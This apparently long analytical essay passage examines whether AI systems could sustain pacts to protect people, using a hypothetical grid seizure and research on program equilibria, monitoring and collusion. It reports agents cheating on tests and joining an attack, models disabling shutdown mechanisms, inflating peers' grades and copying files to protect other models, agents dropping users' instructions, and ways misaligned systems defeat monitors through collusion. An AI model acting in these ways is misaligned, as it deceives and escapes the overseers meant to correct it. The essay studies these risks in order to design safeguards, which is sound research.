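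A system no longer benefits from shirking, because if it stays out, the others do too. Earlier, stopping B was worth 10 to each system, but J would help only if it lost less than 0.3, because its help would almost never change the result. Under the new rule, if J submits a program that stays out, the other eight can't prove that everyone will join, so they stay out too and B keeps the grid. J now gets 10 minus whatever it loses by helping if it joins, and nothing if it doesn't, so it joins whenever it would lose less than 10. A's limit also rises to 10, from 6.6.

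But the rule also gives every member a veto. B could keep the grid by bribing or disabling J, the weakest of the nine. If each system has a 95 per cent chance of being available and verifiable when needed, all nine will be ready only 63 per cent of the time. It would be safer to name only C, D and E, whose combined strength is exactly the 30 required. All three would be ready 86 per cent of the time, and none could shirk without letting B win.

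A could act as a reserve in case one of the three failed, but this would bring back free-riding, because C could stay out and let A do the work. A's program would therefore also have to penalize C by more than C saved by staying out.

If C gains nothing from stopping B, even a perfect enforcement program gives it no motive to do so, and C does best by never submitting one. The nine could address this by linking two promises, so that C receives help against attacks on its own data centres only if it also helps people. C might accept, but it and the other eight would gain more from a pact that left out the promise to people.

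### Many stable pacts

Programs that read each other can make almost any agreement stable. Adam Kalai and three colleagues proved a result of this kind, known as a folk theorem, in 2010. In their result, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player more than that player could guarantee itself with all the others trying to hold its payoff down.

Suppose each of the nine systems can guarantee itself 4. The payoffs below are invented.

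| What the programs enforce | Payoff to each AI system | Payoff to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| Protection of members and people | 6 | 8 |
| Protection of members only | 7 | 3 |
| Sharing out people's property | 9 | 0 |

Every pact in the table gives each system more than 4, so programs could enforce any of them equally well. People submit no program, so the theorem sets no minimum for them. Even if they did, their minimum would be whatever they could keep against all the systems combined, which may be close to nothing. Self-binding can therefore secure a pact that protects people, but it gives the systems no reason to choose that pact over the others. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) describes the same gap in the theory of repeated games, where something beyond the folk theorem has to select the outcome.

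Who writes the programs therefore matters. If developers who still control their systems install the pact that protects people, no single system can gain by leaving it later. But all nine systems together would still prefer 9 to 6, so the programs would also have to prevent the systems from jointly replacing them.

The systems might fail to agree on any pact. Much of the theory assumes that players have already settled on one equilibrium, but *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players who may be wrong about which programs the others will submit. Suppose C and D must contribute 12 units of resources between them to stop B, and each values stopping B at 10 units. If C commits first, visibly and irrevocably, to contributing no more than 4, D does best to contribute the other 8. D has the same incentive to commit first, so both may rush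 to do it. If both commit to the 4-unit limit at the same moment, they contribute at most 8 and B keeps the grid. A pact would need to fix each member's share before anyone could make such a commitment, or let programs fall back on an equal split when their demands conflict.

Simulations give more reason to think that programs can find a cooperative outcome. Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs compete in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the more successful ones spread. Universal defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. The researchers treat this result partly as a warning, because the same transparency would help AI systems collude against people.

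### Whether anyone can check a trained system

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, but a modern AI system is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values called weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that other agents can't make sense of these weights, and that feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computing power. They add that no general method can verify every possible program. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* acknowledges that real agents also have limited time to try to prove things about each other.

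Programs that run each other instead of searching for proofs don't fully solve the problem. To avoid an endless loop of simulations, such a program cooperates without simulating the others in a small fraction of cases. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that three players can sustain cooperation this way in an example where that fraction is below one sixth. But its general theorem for programs that randomize independently covers games in which each player's action affects payoffs separately. Stopping B isn't such a game, because C's help achieves nothing unless D and E also help.

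Even when programs are readable, opponents may misread them. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The three best finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models read code much better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time. If C were that accurate about each of eight other members, and its errors were independent, it would read all eight correctly about 36 per cent of the time. Newer models would presumably do better, but members would have more reason to disguise their code.

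A pact may not need certainty. Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that receive only a hint about their opponent. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that the hint removes. Programs that required 80 per cent confidence that a partner was suitable all defected when transparency was 47 per cent and all cooperated at 48 per cent. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed as little as 7 or 14 per cent transparency, depending on the kind of hint, while those that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds are specific to a game with eight tiny programs, but they suggest that requiring less certainty could make a pact much easier to start, although it would also make the pact easier to cheat.

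Partial transparency fails if members can change their conduct without changing what others see. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players can do this for any action, the stable outcomes of pure strategies are the same as with no transparency. Testing C on simulated seizures of a power grid has this weakness if C can tell a simulation from a real seizure.

Verifying a small program that controls something valuable would be more practical than verifying a whole mind. C could put 3 of its 12 units of strength under the control of a short, readable program that sends them to defend the grid whenever the operators lose control. The other members would have to check only that program and the hardware that stops C from overriding it. This would guarantee that C contributes those 3 units, but the unverified rest of C could still warn B or interfere with the defense.

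### What people could check for themselves

People might not be able to check the evidence that convinces the AI members that a pact is sound. Computer-checked proofs partly solve this problem, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in Duclaux and colleagues' work, but nobody has to trust those agents, because a small, well-tested program called a kernel checks every step. A reader who accepts the kernel, the software library it draws on and the ten definitions the team added can accept the results.

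People could likewise demand a proof that C's program will defend the grid and run it through a checker they had built themselves. They would still have to read the definitions carefully, because a proof that C responds whenever "operators lose control" is useless if the definition counts operators as in control while B ignores their commands. Control of a power grid is also far harder to define than cooperation in a game with two possible moves.

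### Promises that must survive the next update

A verified program protects people only while it stays in place. Developers retrain and replace their systems within months, and a capable system might modify itself. States face a similar problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two reasons why a promise that is believable today may not be believable later.

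A shift in power could make a deposit too small to enforce a pact. Suppose C puts up a deposit worth 20, which it will forfeit if it breaks the pact, and breaking the pact would gain it 5. If that gain grows in proportion to C's strength, and C's strength doubles every eight months, the gain will equal the deposit after sixteen months. To keep deterring C after that, the deposit would have to grow with C's strength.

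The other is that C's aims may change. C may sincerely intend to defend people when it signs, but training or new owners may give it different goals, so even a thorough inspection of its present goals can't establish what goals its successor will have. Patell and Guest also point out that rivals may expect power itself to make a state more aggressive.

Patell and Guest therefore distinguish promises that members would lose something by breaking from *foreclosure guarantees*, which are very difficult or impossible to break. For C, such a guarantee might use chips that run only software the other members have approved. C could then update itself only after proving that the new version would keep the pact. But this would slow improvements and repairs, and C would fall behind any system outside the pact that could update freely. The approving members could also agree to remove the clause about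 people. To prevent that, people would need to hold one of the keys required for approval and use it only after checking the proof. Patell and Guest's more speculative mechanisms, which depend partly on technology that does not yet exist, include escrow deposits and systems that automatically degrade.

### Triggers that nobody can overrule

The other members can read C's program to learn how C will respond to a lockout of the grid's operators, but they can't learn from it whether a lockout has happened. To detect one, the programs must rely on sensors and records, which B might falsify. An enemy could also make nine systems attack B at once by faking a lockout, as Japan's army faked an attack on its own railway.

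Honest errors would also be common if the pact covered many places. Suppose it protects 1,000 power grids, and the sensor on each gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. On average, there would be a false alarm somewhere every ten days. If each grid had three independent sensors, and the pact required at least two to report a lockout on the same day before responding, false alarms would trigger a response about once in 90 years. B would then have to tamper with two sensors to hide a real lockout. But if all three ran the same software, a single flaw could cause them all to fail at once.

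An automatic promise to attack would make chain-ganging worse, because no member could hold back as Russia did in 1912. Members could keep a cancel mechanism, but a violator would try to take control of it, and members that wanted to free-ride would use it.

The limited first responses suggested earlier are the safest to automate, because programs could restore the operators' controls and stop selling computing power to B within seconds, then reverse both steps if the alarm proved false. But if members still had to decide whether to destroy B's data centres, each would again be tempted to leave the most serious cases to others.

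### Experiments with contracts and mediators

Language models respond well to arrangements that make cooperation safe. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others, and told every agent to maximize its own points. They aimed to change the interaction without changing the agents' goals, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* explains.

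In one arrangement, agents could delegate their decisions to a mediator, a program whose full plan was public. A mediator might, for example, cooperate on the agents' behalf only if all of them had delegated. In another, agents could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what each did. The agents wrote the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The table compares these arrangements with repeated play and with reputation, where agents kept changing partners but could see how each partner had behaved before. Scores range from 0, if everyone defected, to 1, if everyone cooperated.

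| Arrangement | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selfish agents can therefore write rules that bind them and benefit from keeping them. Usually at least one proposal had every agent's approval. With mediators, the weaker models were the main exception, since GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when delegating would have benefited them. Reputation worked poorly even though it can sustain cooperation in theory, which is discouraging for pacts that rely on members wanting a good reputation.

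The experiments left out some of the hardest parts of a pact. The software carried out every contract, so no agent could sign one and then refuse to pay. In a real pact, B would have to hand over its penalty after it had taken the grid. The games also had no outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can support cooperation, but also that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. They warn that agents might use the same tools to collude.

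Agents can also write programs that read each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the Kimi K2 model write Python programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game against each other, rewriting the programs over ten rounds. They told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and others just to maximize their payoff. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote programs meant to mislead whoever read them, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. The researchers also simulated populations in which more successful types spread. Both honest and deceptive populations could be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but payoff-maximizers replaced both in the coin game.

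The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round. Later, the agents mostly adapted to what they had already seen the opponent do. An AI pact couldn't depend on learning from past behavior in this way, because people might not survive the violations its members learned from. The study also covered only two players with fully visible code and didn't use formal proofs.

Simpler forms of recognition may also work. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate, which is loosely equivalent to Tennenholtz's program helping its own copy.

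### Enforcers and the harmless

Glass's dictator game is more relevant to people's position. Each player's strategy is a short text that everyone can read. One player holds 60 units and either splits them equally with another or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' texts and decides what the holder's strategy requires. Three models from two developers agreed on more than 93 per cent of these decisions.

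Three of the nine strategies matter most here. *Generous* always shares and never punishes. *Cooperation coalition* refuses to share with players who exploit others or who are generous to exploiters. *Chivalry* treats each player as that player would treat Generous.

Glass simulated what happens when successful strategies spread strongly. In about 80 per cent of 2,000 starting populations, Cooperation coalition and two other conditional strategies became dominant and Generous almost died out. In the remaining 20 per cent, Chivalry survived and Generous kept about a sixth of the population. Both outcomes were almost fully cooperative and had nearly the same total welfare, so authors who cared only about total welfare had no reason to keep Generous. When they made up about 11 per cent of the authors choosing strategies, the outcome that protected Generous stopped being stable.

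People who cannot punish an AI system would be in much the same position as Generous. A pact that penalizes everyone who fails to enforce it, as Axelrod's metanorm did, could penalize the people it was meant to protect. People with no other supply might keep buying electricity from B, and a strict program would count them among B's supporters. The clause against shirking should therefore apply only to AI members.

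A rule like Chivalry's protects the harmless only if enough members follow it. In Glass's game, a player gains about 0.68 by keeping everything instead of sharing with Generous, but loses about 3.43 if a follower of Chivalry doesn't share with it. Exploiting generous players therefore yields a net gain once they outnumber protectors by more than about five to one. With billions of people and a handful of AI systems, the protectors would have to impose much larger losses than they do in the game.

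Chivalry and Cooperation coalition both oppose exploiters, but they also punish each other because they treat Generous differently. Two AI systems could likewise each have a verified program for protecting people and still fight over what protection requires. Members would have to agree on one rule before locking their programs.

### One enforcer built together

The members could avoid verifying ten separate promises by building one enforcer together. In AI 2027, a scenario by forecasters, an American and a Chinese AI system design a new one called Consensus-1. Its overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between the two sides, whatever later orders or retraining it receives. One of the designers is misaligned, so the design has to satisfy parties with conflicting goals.

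Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes something similar for settling space. Each spacecraft leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stay stronger than anyone else in the new colony. It would enforce a few rules, such as respect for property and a ban on creating vast suffering, and otherwise leave the inhabitants alone. Enforcement has to be local because a response from another galaxy could take millions of years. A power grid's defenders face a milder version of this problem, since help could arrive too late if a violator can, within months, become too strong to stop.

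A shared enforcer would solve much of the free-riding problem, since members would contribute in advance and could not withdraw when B attacked. But if all ten systems gave it the same fraction of their strength, each would have to give 31 per cent to make it 1.5 times as strong as A, and 60 per cent to make it 1.5 times as strong as all ten together. At 60 per cent, the pact would have become a world government with one dominant AI system. A would also have to give up more than any other member, and might refuse.

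Forethought acknowledges that its proposal would lock in a set of rules and require extensive surveillance. If every nightwatchman were identical, one flaw could disable them all or turn them against the people they guarded. Using different designs reduces that danger but raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If ten designs each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is nearly 10 per cent. On Earth, several enforcers could watch each other, but they would face the same problems of agreement and free-riding as the systems that built them.

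Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless the builders could strongly guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. People would have the same reason to insist on this guarantee for an enforcer on Earth. They could focus on checking one system instead of ten, but if they missed a flaw in it, no other system would be strong enough to stop it.

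## When enforcers side with the violator

League members abandoned Abyssinia, but none of them sent troops to help Italy conquer it. AI systems could fail people more badly by helping the violator. If system B seized a power grid, system C might warn B about the planned response, vote that no seizure had happened, or help B hold the grid in return for some of the electricity.

A member that joins the violator weakens the pact more than one that stays out. B has a strength of 20, and the other nine have a combined strength of 80. Stopping B takes 1.5 times its strength, or 30, so members with a combined strength of 50 could stay out and the pact would still work. If members with a combined strength of *s* join B instead, the rest have 80 − *s* and need 1.5 × (20 + *s*), so the pact fails once *s* exceeds 20. A joining B would be enough, and so would C and D joining together.

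### How misaligned systems spread

Besides the bargaining model described earlier, Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* works out what happens when AI systems police each other. Aligned systems leave a share *x* of their resources to people and keep 1 − *x*. Misaligned systems leave nothing, but monitors detect each one with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − *σq*. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones spread whenever

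*σq* < *x*.

Now suppose the monitors come from the same population, and misaligned monitors never report anyone. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population, the chance of detection falls from *q*₀ to *q*₀(1 − *z*). Misaligned systems therefore become safer as they spread, and the population has a tipping point at

*z* = 1 − *x*/(*σq*₀).

Misaligned systems die out below this share and take over above it. The following results use *σ* = 0.5 and *q*₀ = 0.8.

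| Share that aligned systems leave to people | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75% misaligned |
| 20% | 50% misaligned |
| 30% | 25% misaligned |
| 40% or more | none; misaligned systems always spread |

The more that aligned systems give to people, the fewer misaligned systems it takes to overturn the arrangement. One large misaligned system can be enough, because the model measures the misaligned share by resources, not by number of systems. If A were the only misaligned system of the ten, that share would be 30 per cent. If the aligned systems gave 30 per cent of their resources to people (*x* = 0.3), they would keep 70 per cent, while A would keep 72 per cent on average. A's advantage would grow as detection got worse.

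The model is too optimistic in one respect, because *σ* stays the same however strong the misaligned systems become. It may be too pessimistic in another, since a misaligned monitor might report a rival. If a fraction *r* of misaligned monitors report violations anyway, the tipping point becomes

*z* = (1 − *x*/(*σq*₀)) / (1 − *r*).

With *x* at 0.3, the tipping point rises from 25 to 50 per cent if half of the misaligned systems report violators, and disappears if three quarters do. So a lot depends on whether they would report each other or cover for each other.

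### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Many of the agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages. The Hugging Face break-in mentioned earlier grew out of this contact.

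In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during the attack joined it. Those that joined recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help everyone cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

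Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent's reasoning for continuing included the words "peers doing it". As of late August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. A few agents did set limits. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong point to one agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which had played a leading part, vetoed a plan to deceive people.

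In Google DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, most of the agents that knew about the cheating objected. This may be because DeepMind's cheating agents claimed problems that honest agents were still working on, whereas OpenAI's agents lost nothing when another agent cheated and could use whatever that agent discovered. The groups also formed differently. As Anderson notes, an agent was unlikely to find OpenAI's message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so most honest agents never saw it.

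Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressured them, in one case with the words "please honor commit". A pact needs members willing to make this kind of sacrifice, but these agents made it to help the violators.

OpenAI thinks its training contributed to the incident. It had trained agents to work under a coordinating agent, which may have taught them to defer to other agents in general. A system with this habit might help enforce a pact or break it, depending on who asked first. This possible habit is one reason not to read the incident as evidence of loyalty among AI systems in general. Another is that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and they all had the same goal.

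### Protecting a peer from shutdown

A second line of research tests whether one AI system will protect another it has been asked to assess. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes experiments by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. A model worked for a fictional company and had to grade another model or manage the files that contained it. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. Nobody told it to prevent this, but it could read a record of how well the two had worked together.

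All seven models in the first version of the study sometimes protected the other model. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its files to safety, or graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good history with the other model. The later version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports the same tendency in eight models from six developers. The models protected cooperative peers most, but also some they recognized as uncooperative.

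An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirms the effect in five models but not its exact size. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differ from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they ran that model again. The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, protection for the human and for the AI didn't differ significantly.

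This makes a special loyalty to other AI systems less likely, and it is partly good for people, because C might also be reluctant to hurt people. But a system that doesn't want to hurt anyone it has worked with is a poor enforcer. In Mohseni's model, inflated grades lower *q*, and a refusal to shut anything down lowers *σ*. If aligned systems left people 30 per cent and leniency cut *q*₀ from 0.8 to 0.4, *σq*₀ would be only 0.2, and misaligned systems would spread from the start.

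Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly instead of cheating. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeals process. A pact could cope with open refusals because the other members would know they had to replace C, but they could not plan around a member that secretly altered the evidence. Members might also resist less if the first sanction were to make B return the grid, since they would not have to destroy a system they had worked with.

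### Agents that fought each other

Other experiments produced conflict instead of solidarity. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one in which three copies of a model each had to translate the same software into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to shut down each other's programs, lock each other out and disguise their own work as another agent's.

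The outcome depended on the model. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. More capable models were not always gentler, though, since some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace.

These agents were copies of one model, like most of OpenAI's, so similarity alone does not make agents cooperate. The bigger difference is whether the agents could all have what they wanted. Any number of agents can use the same trick to cheat on a test, but the software could have only one final language. Only one system can control a power grid, but the electricity is easy to divide, so B could turn a rival into an accomplice by sending it some.

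A truce between AI systems can also leave out the people they work for. In many of the truces Anthropic reported, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they settled the dispute with a tournament to find the fastest version of the software, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. The agents didn't ask any of the users whether they accepted the result. One agent planned to propose tests that looked neutral but favoured its own language.

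### Whether misaligned systems would ally against people

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that trying to play misaligned systems off against each other would fail, even if the systems disliked each other more than they disliked people. Systems with different goals have no obvious reason to be loyal to each other, but the paper's main argument is that powerful parties negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones. It compares people to a tribe that tries to profit from the rivalry between two colonial powers. The tribe makes one power an offer, but before the next meeting the two powers have talked many times, discovered the scheme and made each other better offers.

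People would be in a similar position if they offered 2 units of strength to C to act against B. B could find out and offer C 3 units before people had finished discussing their next bid. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the essay also suggests that AI systems might jointly build a successor they all trust. People could not take part, because if they knew how to check an AI system's values, they would not have built misaligned systems.

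One commenter replies that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that it mattered which of them a tribe chose as an ally. The commenter thinks this is partly why the Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The essay's author answers that the colonized seldom ended up better off. Both claims can be true, which suggests that rivalry among AI systems might save some people without protecting people in general.

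The same commenter expects some systems to be partly aligned, which would give them a natural reason to unite to protect people. Misaligned systems would then form a coalition against them, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. This scenario is more plausible than one in which every system is equally indifferent. But it helps people only if the partly aligned coalition is stronger, so it matters a lot whether A belongs to it.

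Another objection is that systems with different owners have little reason to be transparent to each other. A company would not want a rival's system to inspect its own, because the inspection might expose trade secrets and weaknesses. But a company has good reason to inspect its own system, so C's owner might discover C's plans before B had grounds to trust C. Methods that let AI systems trust each other might also help the people watching them. If C recruited accomplices by message, for example, an investigator could pose as a potential accomplice.

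This objection is strong while owners control their systems, but the systems may not obey. OpenAI's agents found each other even though the company intended to keep them apart. After some agents impersonated others, the agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, so within days they were building ways to trust each other.

### How transparency helps collusion

The previous section described programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. A protective pact could use them to make sure that C and D both act against B, but C and D could also use them to make sure that neither reports the other. Duclaux and colleagues model oversight as the Prisoner's Dilemma from that section, except that the systems keep quiet about each other's violations instead of helping each other. People want both systems to report, but each gets 2 if both keep quiet and nothing if both report.

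Silence becomes stable once the programs can read each other, and it is mathematically indistinguishable from an agreement to defend a power grid. Even partial knowledge, such as knowing that they belong to the same model family, may help the programs keep silent. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that oversight designers should control how much AI systems can learn about each other, but a pact needs its members to learn enough to rely on each other.

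Agents can sometimes collude without access to code. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods in the same market and told each to maximize its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not talk at all, they watched the public price list and matched each other to the penny. A public record of what each member contributes would help a pact catch shirkers, but it could also show members that nobody had broken a secret bargain.

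Members could reveal only the small program that controls their contribution to the grid's defence. They would then know enough to rely on each other in an emergency, but not enough to verify a promise to stay silent. But if they could lock any program, they could write a second one to enforce that promise, so people, or hardware that people control, would have to decide which programs a member may lock.

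People could also reward every system that truthfully reported a violation. If the reward were more than 2, reporting would be worth more than silence even when both systems reported. Rewarding only a system that reported alone would not work with programs that read each other, because each would predict the other's report and report too. Rewards would again encourage false accusations, so systems would have to supply evidence that others could check. B could also outbid the people offering the reward, using electricity it had taken from them.

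### Different models and outside monitors

Copies of a model make poor monitors of each other partly because they make the same mistakes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their piece of the project the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. Anderson worries that whatever leads one agent to misbehave in a situation will affect many others in the same situation, even if none has a lasting plan to do harm.

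Suppose each of three monitors misses 20 per cent of violations. All three miss the same violation 0.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 20 per cent of the time if they always make the same errors. If a shared flaw makes all of them miss 10 per cent of violations, adding more monitors with that flaw can't bring the failure rate below 10 per cent.

The investigation of the OpenAI agents had this problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records to read, many millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had tried to slip a malicious change into a private project under an innocent description, and the first AI analyst failed to make the deception clear. A second analyst suggested the first might have been too harsh, partly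 because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no evidence of deliberate lying, but could not rule it out.

Anderson recommends monitors from different model families, which would probably have fewer flaws in common. But different developers can still produce the same flaw. Peer preservation, for example, appeared in models from six developers. Britain's AI Security Institute also found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs, although Anderson considers that incident less serious than OpenAI's. Even members from different developers would have reason to collude if B paid each of them.

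Hiding identities might remove some of the bias. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes that AI supervisors should not know which model they are assessing. The replication of the peer-preservation study suggests that hiding a system's history with the judge may matter more, since protection grew with past cooperation and was about as strong when a human was being protected. In a pact, a judge could read an anonymous account of what happened at the grid, but the members carrying out the sanction would still have to know that B was the violator.

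A diverse group also has to listen to the member that disagrees. Anthropic gave each agent in groups of four some facts that the others lacked, so they could find the right choice only by sharing what they knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. If only D had noticed that the grid's operators had lost control, most of these groups might have decided not to act. This is another reason to let a single well-supported report trigger the return of the grid.

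The tipping point also explains why Mohseni recommends outside monitors, since they don't get worse at detection as misalignment spreads. With *x* at 0.3, if only half the monitors were outsiders and no misaligned insider ever reported anyone, the tipping point would still rise from 25 to 50 per cent, the same increase as if half the misaligned monitors reported their rivals.

People are the most obvious outsiders, but they can't read the records fast enough without AI. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse a few days of activity. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own records as a test. Operators could still tell whether their own controls worked. Developers could build separate AI monitors for the rest, but somebody would have to check the monitors. Anderson warns that if models earn high rewards by misbehaving, adding another AI grader may only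 teach them to hide the misbehaviour better or to collude with the grader.

Outside monitors also raise only *q*. If the members strong enough to stop B had accepted a share of the electricity, *σ* would be close to zero, and B would keep the grid no matter how many monitors reported it.
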